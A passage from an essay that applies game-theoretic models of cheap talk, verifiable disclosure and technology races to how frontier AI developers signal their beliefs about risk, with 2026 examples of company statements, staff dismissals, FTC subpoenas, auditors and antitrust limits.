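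With more messages, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, or a sender near the boundary would exaggerate. At a bias of 0.05, three messages are possible, covering 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. Four aren't, because even if the first range had no length, the other three would need lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. In general, k messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)).

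| Bias | Most messages possible | Share of the scale that the vaguest message covers | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 0.29 |

In the last row the receiver learns nothing, because the sender would give the same message whatever it knew. The bias also makes some messages vaguer than others. A sender that wants its rivals to be cautious can give precise reassurance, but its strongest warning covers everything from 0.47 up. A company that wants to look safe has the opposite bias, so its reassurance covers the lower 53% of the scale and its strongest warning covers only the top 13%. A warning from a company that would rather not give one therefore deserves much more attention than the same warning from a company that gains from alarm.

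The sender doesn't benefit from this on average. The receiver allows for the bias, so the sender can't raise the average level of caution, and the receiver's errors hurt the sender too. Before the sender learns t, both sides would prefer the arrangement with the most messages. Two developers could therefore sincerely agree that frank talk would benefit them both, and still be unable to talk frankly once one of them had information to share.

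An intermediary can help by being unreliable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by Roger Myerson in which the sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt can make honest communication possible where a reliable messenger would have failed. In the developers' case, the gain is negligible at a bias of 0.05, but at 0.25, where direct talk conveys nothing, the best possible intermediary would cut the receiver's average squared error by a quarter.

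All this assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias. Developers don't know each other's biases, and a developer's bias may change direction depending on the audience. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish probabilities, but developers could misreport them without penalty unless somebody could check them.

### When silence gives bad news away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models checkable claims as a persuasion game in which a salesman may conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

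Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody published their score, people would assume an average of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. People would then assume an average of 25 for those who stayed silent, so developers above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

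The argument fails if nobody knows which developers have a score. Say half of them have run the test. A developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran it, and in equilibrium those scoring below 41 stay silent. Even if 90% have run the test, those scoring below 24 stay silent. Some developers will also stay silent if publishing harms them by revealing trade secrets or showing attackers a weakness. If that harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, those scoring below 20 stay silent.

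The audience may also be too trusting. In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Developers deciding about a new kind of model would get little such feedback.

AI adds a further complication, since the same test result can be both good and bad news. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, it showed customers and investors how capable the model was, even though it seemed to be admitting something against its interest. If a developer said nothing about such a test, regulators might suspect that the model was dangerous, while investors might suspect that it was weak.

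One developer's disclosure can also affect whether others disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that, under some conditions, disclosures encourage one another when concealing information itself reduces an informant's payoff, but discourage one another when disclosing it does. In the second case, adding informants can leave the audience worse off. Penalizing concealment would therefore have an advantage over appealing to developers to be open, as long as somebody could detect the concealment.

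### Does openness make a race safer?

Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful technology. Each state has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety lowers the state's performance in the race by one unit. The safety level is also the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. A disaster is equally bad for both states. If there is no disaster, how bad it is to lose depends on the states' enmity, η, which is greater than 0 and at most 1.

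The effect of openness depends on how decisive small leads are. A state whose performance is 0.1 ahead wins 65% of the time at a decisiveness of 6, and 52% of the time at 1. At low decisiveness, the race is safer if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, but at high decisiveness this openness can make the race more dangerous. In one example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

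The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins, shows why. If capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero with a lead of 0.9 or more, 50% with a lead of 0.45, and 90% with a lead of 0.09. Openness therefore makes a race safer when one rival is far ahead and more dangerous when the rivals are close. States that don't know even their own capabilities take the fewest risks, or at least no more than states that know only their own, because neither rival can tell whether cutting corners would help it win.

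The historical examples are suggestive, but Emery-Xu and his coauthors chose them to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it was too far behind to catch up. Americans believed they were behind and raced to catch up. By 1961, when they discovered the mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But a false boast might have alarmed them under almost any theory. Sputnik, the first satellite, showed that the Soviet program really was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own four months later. South Africa avoided such a response by building its nuclear weapons in secret.

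Openness looks better in Fudenberg and Koh's game, where hidden capabilities make joint pacing harder to sustain. The results probably differ mainly because developers in that game keep adjusting their speed. One that sees its rival racing can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages racing. Emery-Xu's states choose their safety spending only once, so they can use what they know about a rival to beat it but not to hold it to a bargain. Developers near the frontier make many decisions, which favors openness unless the next decision gives one of them a lead that the others can never close.

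Neither model includes developers who misjudge danger. Developers could, in principle, share their evidence of danger and keep their capabilities secret, which would correct optimists without revealing how close the race is. In practice, evidence of danger and information about capabilities overlap. A report that an AI system can break into a well-defended network is evidence about risk, but it also shows rivals how far ahead the system's developer is.

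### What developers tell different audiences

Anthropic's 2026 statements show how hard it is to infer a single belief from what a company says. In a September essay, Amodei called for slowing down. In its stock market filing, the company treated automating AI research as necessary to keep up with rivals. In its risk assessment, it found that AI's contribution to its research had not yet reached its threshold for automation.

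These statements are compatible, because Amodei was writing about future systems and the whole industry, the filing concerned Anthropic's business, and the risk assessment covered particular models. But a rival that wanted to know whether Anthropic would take the next step would get a different impression from each. Securities law also gives companies a reason to list even unlikely risks, because investors can sue over a danger the company failed to mention but seldom over one it mentioned that never materialized. So a warning in a filing is better evidence that the company's lawyers thought of a risk than that its leaders expect it.

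OpenAI has similar mixed motives. It wrote in August that many outside models would soon match the capabilities behind the July break-in. This may well be true and is a useful warning to defenders, but it also makes OpenAI's own contribution to the danger look smaller. Rivals can check the claim as those models appear, which makes it more informative than a general statement of concern.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

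Staff can tell outsiders what a company's official statements leave out, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how easily outsiders can lose this source of information. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of the violations.

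The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

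Both accounts could be partly right, since somebody can break a rule about sensitive information while trying to share something important about safety. An independent person who read the policies and the messages could probably tell whether the three broke the rules, but might not be able to tell why OpenAI dismissed them rather than responding more mildly. The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The three feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly. If staff now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question, rivals and the public will learn less about what OpenAI's researchers believe.

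### Subpoenas and auditors

Governments can compel companies to hand over documents they wouldn't share voluntarily. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Internal documents are better evidence of a company's beliefs than its public statements. But the FTC collects such documents to look for unfair or deceptive practices, not to inform rivals, and employees who expect subpoenas may stop putting their doubts in writing.

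Outside auditors could provide information more regularly. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If an auditor confirmed which tests a company had run, this would restore the condition that Milgrom's argument needs, because a company with a bad result could no longer pass for one that had never tested. Rivals would then treat its silence as evidence of a bad result.

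It is uncertain whether the auditors will do this. The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what standards they should apply. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also favor a lenient one. No Chinese developer is among the six, so American developers would learn more from the audits about each other than about the rivals they often give as their reason for hurrying.

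### What competitors may tell each other

Antitrust law discourages developers from directly sharing their views on risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies several possible concerns about cooperation on safety, including limits on output and the sharing of competitively sensitive information. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

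Developers can share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a pilot that year, which gave each some direct evidence about the other's safeguards.

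Antitrust law probably interferes least with sharing the information that is already easiest to share, such as reports of past accidents. These reports help rivals avoid the same mistakes and contain little about prices or products. But to interpret a rival's restraint, a developer would need to know which models the rival had considered building, when it had considered them, and why it decided against them. Those are business plans, and two competitors that exchanged them could use the discussion to agree on how much to produce.

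An intermediary could avoid much of this problem by collecting the plans and passing on only a count. A developer could then learn that all four rivals had examined a step and rejected it as too dangerous, without learning anyone's launch date. It would know, rather than guess, that the top row of the first table applied. With only five developers, though, each might guess who had said what, and a regulator would still have to decide whether the arrangement was legal.

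### Disclosures that are expensive to fake

Economists mostly study claims that nobody can falsify or claims that cost nothing to falsify, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes. Most of what developers disclose lies somewhere between the two:

| Disclosure | What a developer would risk by faking it | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A speech or essay | Some reputation | Whether the speaker had other motives |
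| A warning in a securities filing | Lawsuits, mainly over omissions | How likely the company thinks the danger is |
| Test results that outsiders can reproduce | Quick exposure | What the company's leaders conclude from them |
| Access like an employee's for an evaluator | Discovery of whatever it was hiding | Beliefs that nobody wrote down or voiced |
| A delay to a finished, profitable model | Revenue and customers | Whether danger was the reason |

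A sacrifice is convincing when only a developer that believed in the danger would make it. Suppose a developer loses 2 units by delaying, but its rivals slow down in response, which brings it a commercial gain of 1. A developer that was bluffing would lose 1 unit overall. A worried developer that valued the reduction in danger at 3 would gain 2, so rivals can take a delay as evidence of worry. If delaying lost the developer only half a unit, a bluffer would gain too, and rivals could learn nothing from the delay because both kinds of developer would choose it.

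By this standard, OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in the summer was better evidence of concern than its support for the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. But the halt followed a public break-in, so OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reputation as well as reduce the danger. Letting evaluators in is most convincing if the company can't remove them after an unwelcome finding.

None of these acts would reveal the steps that developers quietly reject. An evaluator inside each company could record each step the company examined and rejected as too dangerous, along with the date and the evidence it used. The evaluator would have to confirm that the company had the computing power and a working plan for the step, since otherwise a company could claim credit for rejecting steps it couldn't have taken. If the evaluator also recorded the steps the company never examined, rivals could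 tell whether its silence about a step meant that it had found the step too dangerous or had never examined it.
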